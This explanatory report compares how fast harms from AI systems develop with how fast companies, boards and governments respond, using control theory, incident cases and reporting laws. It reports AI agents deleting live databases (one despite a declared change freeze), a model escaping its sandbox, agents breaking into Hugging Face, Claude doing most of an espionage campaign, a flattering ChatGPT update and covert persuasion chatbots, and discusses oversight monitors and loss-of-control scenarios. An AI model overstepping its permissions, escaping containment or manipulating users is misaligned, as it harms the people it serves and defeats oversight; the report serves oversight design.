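Rasmussen also describes a slow kind of failure, in which people under pressure to save time and money keep adjusting how they work, and these adjustments tend to move the organisation towards the limit of safe operation. If several safeguards overlap, breaking one has no visible effect, so nobody corrects it. He gives the example of the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different parts of the shipping company had made separate decisions about passenger numbers, timetables and docking, and no decision-maker could see how they combined.

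A board that met monthly might have had time to correct this drift, but it would have needed to know about it. Rasmussen notes that a control system can perform no better than its measurements. Faster decisions would have made little difference without better information.

### A control structure from legislature to operator

Leveson's accident model, called STAMP, treats safety as a matter of enforcing constraints, such as the rule that a machine must have no power while its access door is open. Accidents happen when the control structure fails to enforce the constraints, which can occur even if every component works as designed. She draws separate structures for developing a system and for operating it. The operating side looks roughly like this:

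| Level | What it passes down | What it hears from below |
|---|---|---|
| Congress and state legislatures | Laws, and funding for regulators | Government reports, hearings, lobbying, accidents |
| Regulators, industry associations, unions, insurers, courts | Regulations, standards, certificates, penalties | Incident and maintenance reports, whistleblowers |
| Company management | Safety policy, standards, resources | Operations reports |
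| Operations management | Work instructions and procedures | Problem reports, audits, requests for changes |
| Human operators and automated controllers | Commands to the equipment | Displays and sensor readings |

The designers of the first implanted pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office while the device was programmed. Later, children began to receive pacemakers, and the assumptions behind the safety analysis no longer held. Clinics have to report such a change to the manufacturer, and perhaps to the regulator, and any new constraint then has to be passed back down. Until that happens, every level can do its job properly and still enforce rules meant for different patients.

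Leveson lists time lags as possible flaws at three points in the control loop. Feedback may arrive late, a command may take effect late, and the controller's model of the process may not account for either delay. If commands take effect slowly, the controller has to predict when action will become necessary. If feedback is slow, it has to predict when an earlier action will have worked, so that it doesn't repeat the action needlessly.

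Freezing the controls until a person responds gives people time to think only if the process is safe in its current state. At an English chemical plant, programmers had told the control computer to respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving all the controls as they were. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, just after catalyst had entered the reactor and as the computer was starting to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water at a low rate, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

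There can also be gaps in responsibility between two controllers. In 1994 American fighter aircraft shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. An Army base controlled the helicopters' flights while an Air Force base controlled everything else in that airspace, and their nearest common superior was far above both. Leveson cites the researcher Faverge's suggestion that communication becomes harder and risk increases as more levels of management separate workers from a common manager. If an AI agent moved from one company's network into another's, their nearest common overseer might be a regulator or a court, which usually works much more slowly than either company's duty staff.

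According to Leveson, the usual remedy for time lags is to delegate control to lower levels that receive information sooner. She adds that when technology changes quickly, those levels may also have to modify the rules they receive from above.

### Applications to AI governance

Recent work on AI oversight uses parts of these models, mostly to organise roles. Gaube and colleagues build on Rasmussen's levels to provide a template for recording who monitors an AI system and who may intervene. They hold that an overseer needs to understand when action is necessary and have the power to take it, which is close to Ashby's conditions. They warn that overseers who have responsibility without this power create only an illusion of control. Their diagrams show how information and interventions flow between layers, but the layers have broad time scales rather than measured delays.

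Manheim and Homewood use "control" as control theory defines it. They cite early results in that field showing that control depends on a known system and sufficient feedback. They also classify supervision methods and provide a scale for how mature a company's supervision is. They criticise models that reduce human control to a simple loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Most of the difficulty lies in orienting, which means working out what the observations mean. This suggests that a company could speed up its alerts and approvals and still lose hours trying to understand the incident.

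*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) reviews 130 studies and proposes fixed limits that would automatically block a model's release. It contrasts AI capability that grows exponentially with institutions that respond linearly. The figure illustrating this contrast is conceptual, so it can't show how many months behind a particular regulator is, which would require measuring both the harm and the response.

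Another reason to measure is Rasmussen's argument that researchers have to analyse the stability of such a control structure for a particular kind of hazard, not in general. A regulator might be fast enough to deal with gradual bias in hiring software but far too slow for a self-spreading attack.

### Decisions at meetings

The controllers in the delay equations act continuously, whereas boards and legislatures mostly act at meetings. This changes the mathematics. Suppose that a deviation would grow *G*-fold between two meetings if nobody acted. At each meeting the board chooses a steady corrective push that lasts until the next one. Let *g* be the strength of that push, as a multiple of the push that would just hold the deviation at its present size. Then:

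*deviation at the next meeting = [G − g(G − 1)] × deviation now*

The deviation shrinks from one meeting to the next only if the bracket is between −1 and 1. However long the interval, an ideal value of *g* makes the bracket zero, so the limit of 1.44 doubling times doesn't apply to a board like this. But the strength of the board's response must be within a fraction 1/*G* of that ideal. If fraud losses double every month and the board meets every three months, *G* is 8 and the response has to be within 12.5% of the ideal. With a meeting every six months, the margin is 1.6%. Each extra doubling between meetings halves the permitted error. These figures apply only if the board has up-to-date information and its decisions take effect at once.

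Response latency can be compared with harm time even if overseers do not act continuously. If a fault starts the day after a quarterly meeting, the latency includes the wait for the next meeting unless someone can call an emergency session.

### Disagreement about the target

A thermostat has one set point, but Rasmussen notes that a society wants employment and a healthy trade balance as well as safety. Without an agreed target, it makes little sense to ask whether an institution has overshot or to calculate how strong a correction should be.

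Harm time depends on a stated limit, so people who agree on all the measured times can still disagree about whether a layer is fast enough if they set different limits. In the earlier example of the copied customer records, the 55-minute response was fast enough for a company that could tolerate losing 60,000 records. If the regulator will tolerate losing only 10,000, the harm time is ten minutes and the same response is 45 minutes too slow.

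Disagreement also takes time to resolve, so bargaining during an incident delays the response. People with different aims may still find it easier to agree beforehand on a limit nobody wants to cross than on the best way to run the system.

### Learning from accidents

Institutions can change their own rules, so the proofs about controllers with a fixed rule don't cover them. How much this helps depends on how often they get a chance to learn. Rasmussen distinguishes three kinds of accident. Statistics can guide the prevention of frequent small accidents, such as injuries at work. For less frequent ones, such as hotel fires and train collisions, investigators can improve designs after each accident. For rare disasters, such as nuclear meltdowns, designers have to predict the accident, because society can't accept enough of them to learn by experience.

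Learning can also take a long time. Leveson writes that high-pressure steam engines transformed industry in the early nineteenth century but often exploded. Engineers did not understand what was happening inside the boilers until well after the middle of the century, and safety devices added before then did not work. *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) concludes that when hazards change frequently, risk management can no longer rely on responses to past accidents.

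A company that has learned from one AI incident may recognise the next one sooner, or prevent it with a better constraint. This can shorten the response time for familiar faults, sometimes greatly, but not for the first fault of a new kind. A process that keeps changing will produce more new kinds of fault.

### Influence from below

In the simple theory, information flows up and commands flow down. *Complex systems* (2011) objects to treating society as such a hierarchy, because unions and corporate lobby groups influence the state without being contained in it. A business group may affect government policy and a hospital system's strategy at the same time. *Simon on complexity* (2013) calls Simon's account of social complexity "significantly incomplete" in light of later theory. Simon did recognise that real organisations have many links outside the lines of formal authority, but a later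 commentary, also called *The architecture of complexity*, says he could only hope that these links matter less than the hierarchy.

Leveson's model includes lobbying among the legislature's sources of feedback. This is realistic, but lobbyists, unlike a thermometer, have an interest in the result. Rasmussen found an example in shipping, where owners influenced the classification societies that inspect and certify ships. The owners and the societies worked together and did not keep legislators adequately informed. Competition in the depressed market of the 1980s also stopped insurers and national authorities from acting as a check on safety.

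A controller with no delay can still fail if the reports it receives are biased. Suppose a deviation grows at a rate *a*, and the regulator pushes back with a gain of 2*a* on whatever the company reports. If the company reports less than half of the true deviation, the push is too weak and the deviation keeps growing, even if the regulator responds immediately.

The objection therefore undermines any claim that speeding up a layer is enough to make it effective. It also weakens the comparison with cascade control, because an inner loop is supposed to follow the target it receives, whereas an institution can lobby for an easier one. But it gives little reason to relax the time limits. A regulator's total delay must still be shorter than the harm time, even though a company can lengthen that delay by withholding information or contesting an order, and a whistleblower can shorten it by reporting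 early.

### Legitimacy

A controller's job is to reduce deviations from a target, and any delay makes it less effective. A legislature also authorizes other bodies to act. Hearings, consultation and votes take months partly because they give the people affected a chance to object, and a law passed without them might come sooner but be less legitimate. The delay equations therefore don't show that every upper layer should be as fast as possible.

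Debate gives a legislature's decisions legitimacy, but it takes time, and an incident continues in the meantime. The legislature can hold that debate beforehand and grant a regulator emergency powers, with conditions on their use and a review afterwards.

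## How fast do harms from AI systems develop?

Documented harms from AI systems have taken from a few seconds to several years to develop. Whether an oversight layer can act after a harm begins or has to prevent it depends on how long that harm takes.

### Seconds to minutes: deleted data

Agents that write software often hold passwords to a company's live systems, where one command can do a lot of damage. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, lost its main database and its backups on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* (2026). The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international register of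 AI incidents. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent sent a single command to the company's cloud provider, which allowed that command to wipe the backups as well. Much of this comes from an account that the founder, Jer Crane, published afterwards.

Nobody could have stepped in within nine seconds. But a person typing the same command would have done the same damage just as quickly, so the agent's speed mattered less than how much the command could affect. If the command couldn't have affected the backups, the company could have restored its data, and the harm time would have been however long its customers could manage without the service.

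In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing the agent, had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent could evidently still change the database, so the freeze was an instruction rather than an advance constraint.

In July 2026, an AI agent erased a live database in an incident that took about ten minutes. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 was working on a developer's personal website with a database tool called Prisma. For one comparison, Prisma requires a scratch database, which it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead, and Prisma emptied all 22 tables. The agent reported its own mistake to the developer within minutes,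 but even detection this fast came after the damage. The developer was able to recover most of the data from backups and other sources.

Other reports offer weaker evidence. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* (2026) relays a developer's claim that an agent deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, about 470 a second, but the developer has since removed the original post. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reports that a Swedish production company lost the finished cut of a whole series. Newspaper sources blamed an AI agent, but the broadcaster's programme director blamed human error and a failed backup, and denied that an agent had acted independently. Together, the cases establish that this kind of harm can be over in seconds, but not how often it happens.

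### Hours to days: intrusions

An intruder who gets into one computer usually has to reach others before finding anything valuable. The security company CrowdStrike calls the time between the first computer and the second the breakout time. Its *Global Threat Report* (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 minutes the year before. Although that average includes many criminals working largely by hand, a defender who needed an hour to respond was already too slow to contain a typical attack.

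The best-known intrusion run mostly by AI is a spying operation against about 30 organisations, which Anthropic described in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's model Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, at times sending several requests a second, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts as it found them.

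Claude made several requests a second, but each intrusion could still take longer than seconds. The attackers had to check Claude's results because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work, and a target's defences still have to be explored one step at a time. The OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox needed an hour to find the vulnerability. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in 2026, so an intrusion doesn't need a human attacker.

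### Weeks to months: a released model

A chatbot can harm someone over a long series of conversations, few of which would look alarming alone. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. He had started using it for schoolwork in September 2024 and died about seven months later, in April 2025. OpenAI denies responsibility, but it had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which is a plausible way for such harm to build up.

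Seven months is enough time for duty staff, executives and even some regulators to act, provided a monitor checks whole conversations as well as single messages.

### Persuasion

Many people fear that chatbots could change voters' opinions on a large scale. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

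Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Opinion can therefore shift in one conversation, but only among people who agree to have one. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments, which assign people to such conversations, probably overstate the danger to democracy.

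*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports survey experiments comparing AI with championship debaters and professional canvassers over 18,978 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive, and its advantage came from supplying more information more quickly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, experts who had practised against it could match it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of a conversation's immediate persuasive effect remained a month later.

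Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI persuasion has not been visible outside the laboratory. That is some reassurance, but small shifts in opinion are hard to see. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it would not reveal a 1-point shift.

The harm time depends on how large a shift in opinion is tolerable. In a very close election, even 1 point could be too much. If covert persuasion continued at 1 point every eight weeks, it would take 40 weeks to move opinion by 5 points. The experiment covered only one policy, and it can't establish whether the effect would keep growing, level off or fade.

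### Years: work, markets and human control

Effects on work appear in statistics long after they begin. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to track employment in jobs that AI could partly do. It estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13%, relative to less exposed ones, within three years of generative AI coming into wide use in late 2022. The cause is harder to establish, because higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring affected some of the same occupations.

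It is even harder to say when changes in market structure begin. A few AI suppliers might come to dominate an industry through thousands of separate purchases, with no clear start to the harm. A legislature has time to respond to such changes, but it may spend most of it debating whether they are happening.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) considers an extreme version in which people hand over so many decisions that they permanently lose influence over the future. This scenario is conjecture, but it would not need a sudden disaster. Handing over decisions would not be enough to cause it, since people may keep the power to take them back. The harm time would run until the last moment when people could still do so, and nobody knows how to recognise that moment.

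### What "machine speed" combines

People who say that AI acts at machine speed may mean that each action is quick, that many copies act at once, or that the damage is done before anyone notices. Suppose an agent wrongly issues one $50 refund a minute, and the company can tolerate losing $30,000. Losses reach that limit in ten hours. They would reach it in ten minutes if the agent worked 60 times as fast, or if 60 copies worked at the original speed. Limiting each agent's speed would not slow the losses from the 60 copies, so the company would also need to limit total refunds.

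Late detection lengthens the response latency without changing the harm time. If the fault begins on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday, even one slow agent will have passed the limit. Having a person or some mechanism check the refunds over the weekend is more useful here than slowing the agent down.

Copies of one model usually share its faults, so an error can reach all of its users at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Because so many people used it, complaints came quickly, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update after three days. Wide use can speed up detection when a fault is easy to notice. Covert persuasion on the same scale would probably continue for much longer.

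The PocketOS deletion fits none of these meanings well. One agent caused it with one command, and the founder found out soon afterward. The harm time was so short because a single action could do so much damage.

### Growing capability as a further clock

The harm times above describe the systems that existed when each harm occurred, and AI systems are becoming more capable. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months (roughly 110 days). Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. Growth used to be slower. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan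 Greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times of about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

At 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year. Fixed rules become outdated as it grows, because a rule usually rests on what AI systems could do when it was written. Suppose a company approves a sandbox on the grounds that a skilled person would need 100 hours to break out. A model with a 27-hour horizon would usually fail. At this rate, the horizon will reach 100 hours in about seven months. If breaking out resembles METR's tasks, models will then succeed half the time, even though neither the sandbox nor the rule has changed.

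The rule could fail earlier than that. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, and a company may run thousands of attempts.

Each doubling halves the remaining safety margin, so how long the margin lasts depends on the doubling time, as the time limit for a halt does. A fourfold margin lasts two doublings, which is about seven months at the current rate, compared with 14 months at the old doubling time of 210 days. Making the margin twice as large adds only 3.6 months. A regulator that reviews its limits once a year would need a tenfold margin for it to last until the next review.

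Forecasts of AI capabilities can also become outdated within months. In January 2026, the best model on METR's tasks had a time horizon of about five hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, expected about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, though this estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative.

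A rule can rely more safely on the doubling time than on the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would make the sandbox fail about four months earlier or later.

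*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites data from inside OpenAI and Google suggesting that models reliably complete much shorter tasks in real research work than on benchmarks. The task length that models can handle with 80% success, as estimated from METR's results, was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate, and Naam finds that task length is also growing more slowly in real work. Rules about messy work may therefore last considerably longer than rules about well-defined technical tasks, and breaking out of a sandbox is closer to a well-defined task.

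The time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and a model may finish the task much faster or take longer, so doubling the horizon does not halve the harm time. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a widening gap between capability and control does not prove that control is inadequate, because safeguards may still have a margin. Even a constant gap may already be unsafe. Because capability is growing, the margin needs repeated checks, whatever it was at the start.

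### The "flash war" scenario

In a flash war, automated military systems on opposing sides would escalate a conflict before people could stop them. The name recalls the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Tshilidzi Marwala describes the mechanism in *The Politics of Speed* (2026), an article for the United Nations University. One country's AI estimates a 70% chance of attack and puts its forces on a defensive footing. The other country's AI classifies this as preparation for an attack and responds, which seems to confirm the first estimate.

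Speed alone would not cause this escalation. Suppose each side answers every move with one that is 20% stronger. After ten such responses, the latest move is about six times as strong as the first, whether the exchange takes ten days or ten seconds. If each response is 20% weaker instead, the exchange fades out at any speed. Faster systems shorten the time to harm, but the scenario also requires that both sides' systems tend to escalate and have permission to act on their own.

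Some parts of the mechanism have already occurred. Automated trading systems have reacted to one another faster than people could follow. Warning systems have raised false alarms, as in 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be wrong. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a RAND report (Wong et al., 2020), describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The players were people imagining a future conflict, though, so the result is mainly a reason to take the possibility seriously.

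No flash war has occurred, and Marwala offers no case or measurement. It is unclear whether any two rival states have given AI systems the authority the scenario requires. The full sequence is conjecture, but the harm would be irreversible and perhaps complete within minutes, so it would be unwise to wait for better evidence.

### Harm times compared

The times below come from particular cases, and other examples of the same harm could be faster or slower.

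| Harm time | Kind of harm | Known timing | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to minutes | An agent deletes live data | Nine seconds at PocketOS; about ten minutes for the 22 tables | Several cases, mostly from the victims' own accounts |
| Hours to days | An intruder takes over a network | 29 minutes on average to reach a second computer; an hour for a model to find a way out of its sandbox | Good for single stages, thin for whole intrusions run by AI |
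| Weeks to months | A chatbot gradually harms a user | About seven months in the California lawsuit | A disputed allegation with a plausible mechanism |
| Months to years | Covert persuasion shifts opinion | About 1 percentage point in eight weeks | A randomised experiment on one policy |
| Years | Young workers lose jobs | A relative fall of 13% in less than three years | A measured fall with an uncertain cause |
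| Years or decades | People permanently lose control of important decisions | None | Conjecture |
| Perhaps minutes | Flash war | None | Conjecture, with some support from a wargame |

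## How long do companies and governments take to respond?

Measured response times range from a few seconds, for a driver taking back control of a car, to several years, for a legislature passing a law. Most published figures cover only one or two of the five parts of response latency, often detection alone, so the full latency is longer. Legal deadlines set the longest time a company is allowed for one step, but the actual time can be shorter or longer.

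### People at the controls

Research on automated driving offers some of the best measurements of how quickly a person can take over from a machine. In these experiments, a car drives itself until it signals the driver to take the wheel. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to respond. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds.

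Many of those experiments staged an emergency, but in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton let 26 drivers in a simulator take over when they felt ready. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a median of about four and a half seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and about six for those who had been reading. A designer has to plan for the slow end of that range rather than the median. Steering steadily again takes longer than taking the wheel. *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers needed around 40 seconds.

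These volunteers expected a request at some point and already knew how to drive. A person on call at an AI company may be asleep when the alert arrives, and then has to read through hours of an agent's work.

Chemical plant operators have a job closer to this one. Akintoye and Harrow cite 20 to 30 minutes for answering an alarm, but this is a planning allowance that assumes the operator can tell which alarm matters. At Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. That is one every 2.4 seconds, while about one every ten minutes is manageable under EEMUA's guidance. The trouble had begun about five hours before the explosion, which was plenty of time by the usual standard, but the operators did not find the cause, a shut valve that their screens showed as open.

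The clearest published case involving AI agents is the OpenAI run that continued for another two and a half hours after a person began reviewing it. One incident can't show what is typical, but this one resembles the chemical plant much more than the car.

### Intruders in company networks

Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, investigates break-ins for its clients. In the firm's *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) found that intruders in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and also for North Korean IT workers, who get themselves hired under false identities.

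These figures cover detection only. Criminal intruders take 29 minutes on average to reach a second computer, according to CrowdStrike. At that pace, an intruder could repeat the step almost 700 times in 14 days. The 29-minute and 14-day figures come from different firms' clients, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

Mandiant's cases are not a random sample of companies, because its clients have usually suffered a break-in serious enough to need outside help. The cases also exclude undiscovered intrusions, which makes the median look shorter. The mix of cases changes from year to year, too. Mandiant attributes the latest rise to more well-hidden, long-lasting intrusions, so the typical company may not have become slower. In 2025, 52% of its clients found the first evidence themselves, an improvement from 43% in 2024.

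Attackers have meanwhile nearly removed a delay that used to help defenders. Criminals who specialise in breaking in often pass their access to a second group, which steals data or demands a ransom. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A company could once have left a minor malware alert for a few hours without harm, but Kutscher now recommends treating such alerts as urgent. He does not attribute the change to AI, and writes that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from ordinary human and system failures.

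A company that detects an intrusion late may also have lost the evidence of when it began. One espionage tool stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep their activity records for 90 days. A company with 90 days of records could not work out how long it took to respond to such a long intrusion, because the record of the first day would be gone.

### Withdrawing a faulty update

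The update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering in April 2025 is a rare case in which a company published the times of most steps. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this sequence:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts sending the update to users |
| Friday 25 April | All users have it |
| Sunday 27 April | Staff conclude that the model is misbehaving, and late that night change its standing instructions to reduce the effect |
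| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | The restoration finishes after about 24 hours |

The partial fix took a little over three days and the complete one about five. Most of the time before the partial fix was spent detecting the problem. Staff reached a conclusion on Sunday and made the partial fix that night. The full restoration took another day because OpenAI didn't want to rush and cause new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a quick response left many people exposed.

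OpenAI had a chance to prevent the problem before the release. Some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but automated tests looked good and a trial group of users liked the update, and managers chose to release it. None of the tests measured flattery, and the users' approval was a poor check on it because people often enjoy being flattered. A training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably helped to cause the fault, so reading the same approval ratings faster would have wrongly reassured OpenAI. The company has since committed to blocking releases over such behaviour, even if testers' impressions are the only evidence of it.

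Other companies have responded much faster. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and withdrew it after 78 minutes. But computers that had already crashed could not receive the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. It took about ten days before CrowdStrike reported that roughly 99% were working again. The failure was easy to notice and the decision was simple, so nearly all of the delay came from repairing the computers.

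### Boards

Boards of large American companies meet about eight times a year, according to annual surveys by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart. If the meetings are evenly spaced, they are about 46 days apart, and a fault that begins on a random day starts an average of 23 days before the next one. If news of the fault arrives after executives have sent out the papers for that meeting, the board may not discuss it until the following one.

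A board can also act within days. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed the following Tuesday to bring him back, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. Directors can act this quickly when the choice is simple and they alone have the power to make it. But the concerns of OpenAI's directors about Altman had built up over a much longer time, so those few days cover only the last steps of the response.

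More frequent meetings would shorten the wait but would not give directors the knowledge to run a technical system. Cullen and Brennan found that a board can't control, monitor and oversee a company at once, and this applies however often it meets. A board can dismiss an executive or refuse a budget in an afternoon, but it has to rely on others to stop an AI agent.

### Reporting deadlines

Governments learn about most incidents inside AI companies only if somebody reports them. California, New York and Illinois now have laws requiring developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models, to report incidents. The EU sets reporting deadlines for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, in Article 73 of its AI Act, and separate deadlines for developers of general-purpose models in a voluntary code.

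| Rule | When the clock starts | Time allowed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The company discovers the incident | 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The company learns enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours | Reporting applies from 1 January 2027 |
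| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The company becomes aware of the incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Covers high-risk systems, whose main duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | The company becomes aware of the incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Binds only the companies that have signed it |

The state deadlines come from *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the company must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

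European reporting deadlines depend on the kind of harm. According to the training company AI CERTs' summary of Article 73 of the EU AI Act, companies have two days to report damage to critical infrastructure or a widespread violation of rights, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious harm. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets similar deadlines. It also gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

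Each of these deadlines runs from when the company learns of an incident, which may be long after the harm began. Suppose a developer took 14 days to notice an intrusion, the median among Mandiant's clients. A New York report could arrive 17 days after the intrusion began and a California report 29 days after, and both would be on time. Halving the detection time would bring either report forward by seven days, more than half the 12-day difference between the two laws. The EU code also addresses detection. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories have to look for incidents in press reports, research papers and incident databases, and give outsiders a clear way to report them.

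The states' definitions of a reportable incident delay reports more than their deadlines do. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, and that even the intrusion into Hugging Face may not have qualified. If thieves copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the company would have to tell the three states only if somebody died or was injured as a result, unless the theft fell under another category. The EU code gives companies five days to report the same theft, whether or not anyone is hurt. A duty to report that begins with an injury can help a regulator prevent the next injury but not the one that triggered it, however short the deadline.

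Few of the rules set a deadline for the government to respond, but Article 73 does. The law firm Freshfields notes that national authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of a notification. Official action could therefore come nine days after the company becomes aware of an incident in the most urgent cases, and 22 days after in the least urgent. The European Commission had planned for Article 73 to apply from August 2026. Because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect until the postponed duties for those systems begin.

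Legislatures learn of incidents even later. California's emergency office must send lawmakers an anonymised summary of incidents every year from January 2027. New York's AI office must do the same from January 2028, and the Illinois emergency agency from January 2029. An incident in Illinois in early January 2027 might therefore not appear in a summary for almost two years, although officials can forward individual reports sooner.

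The state deadlines may not last. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft federal law that would override state AI laws and give the federal government power to stop a model's release.

### Rules and laws

Regulators usually need years to write a new rule. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they had taken about four years on average. The fastest took about one year and the slowest nearly 14. The sample was small, and the GAO picked the rules as case studies. In 2012 the GAO reviewed a larger set, 58 workplace safety standards issued since 1981, and found that they had taken more than seven years on average, with a range from 15 months to 19 years.

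Laws can take less time than rules. According to the European Parliament, EU laws that it and the member states agreed at first reading took about a year and a half on average between 2014 and 2019. That average excludes proposals that failed, and many EU laws need further rules or standards before companies can comply with them.

Governments can move much faster when they already have the powers they need. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault exposed some users' chat titles and payment details, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. The authority could act without an AI law because Europe's general data protection law already applied. It also objected to how OpenAI had collected its training data, a practice that began long before the fault.

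Legislatures have sometimes been quick as well. The EU proposed its COVID travel certificate in March 2021 and had the law in operation by July. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, New York's amendment to the RAISE Act was introduced in January 2026 and signed in March. Digital Policy Alert records that the Illinois Senate replaced the whole text of SB 315 and passed it on 21 May 2026, and the House had agreed by 29 May. The governor signed it on 6 July, 46 days after the Senate vote.

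Illinois could move quickly partly because other states had already written similar laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the Illinois act as largely modelled on those of California and New York. California took longer. Its governor vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, and a working group spent months on a report before lawmakers passed SB 53 in September 2025. Although the Illinois act was signed quickly, most of it doesn't apply until January 2027, and its requirement for independent audits doesn't apply until January 2028.

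### Research on policy lags

The economist Milton Friedman divided the delay in government economic policy into three parts: the time officials take to recognise a problem, the time they then take to act, and the time the action takes to have an effect. In AI oversight, the first corresponds to detecting and escalating a problem, the second to deciding and acting, and the third to the action taking effect.

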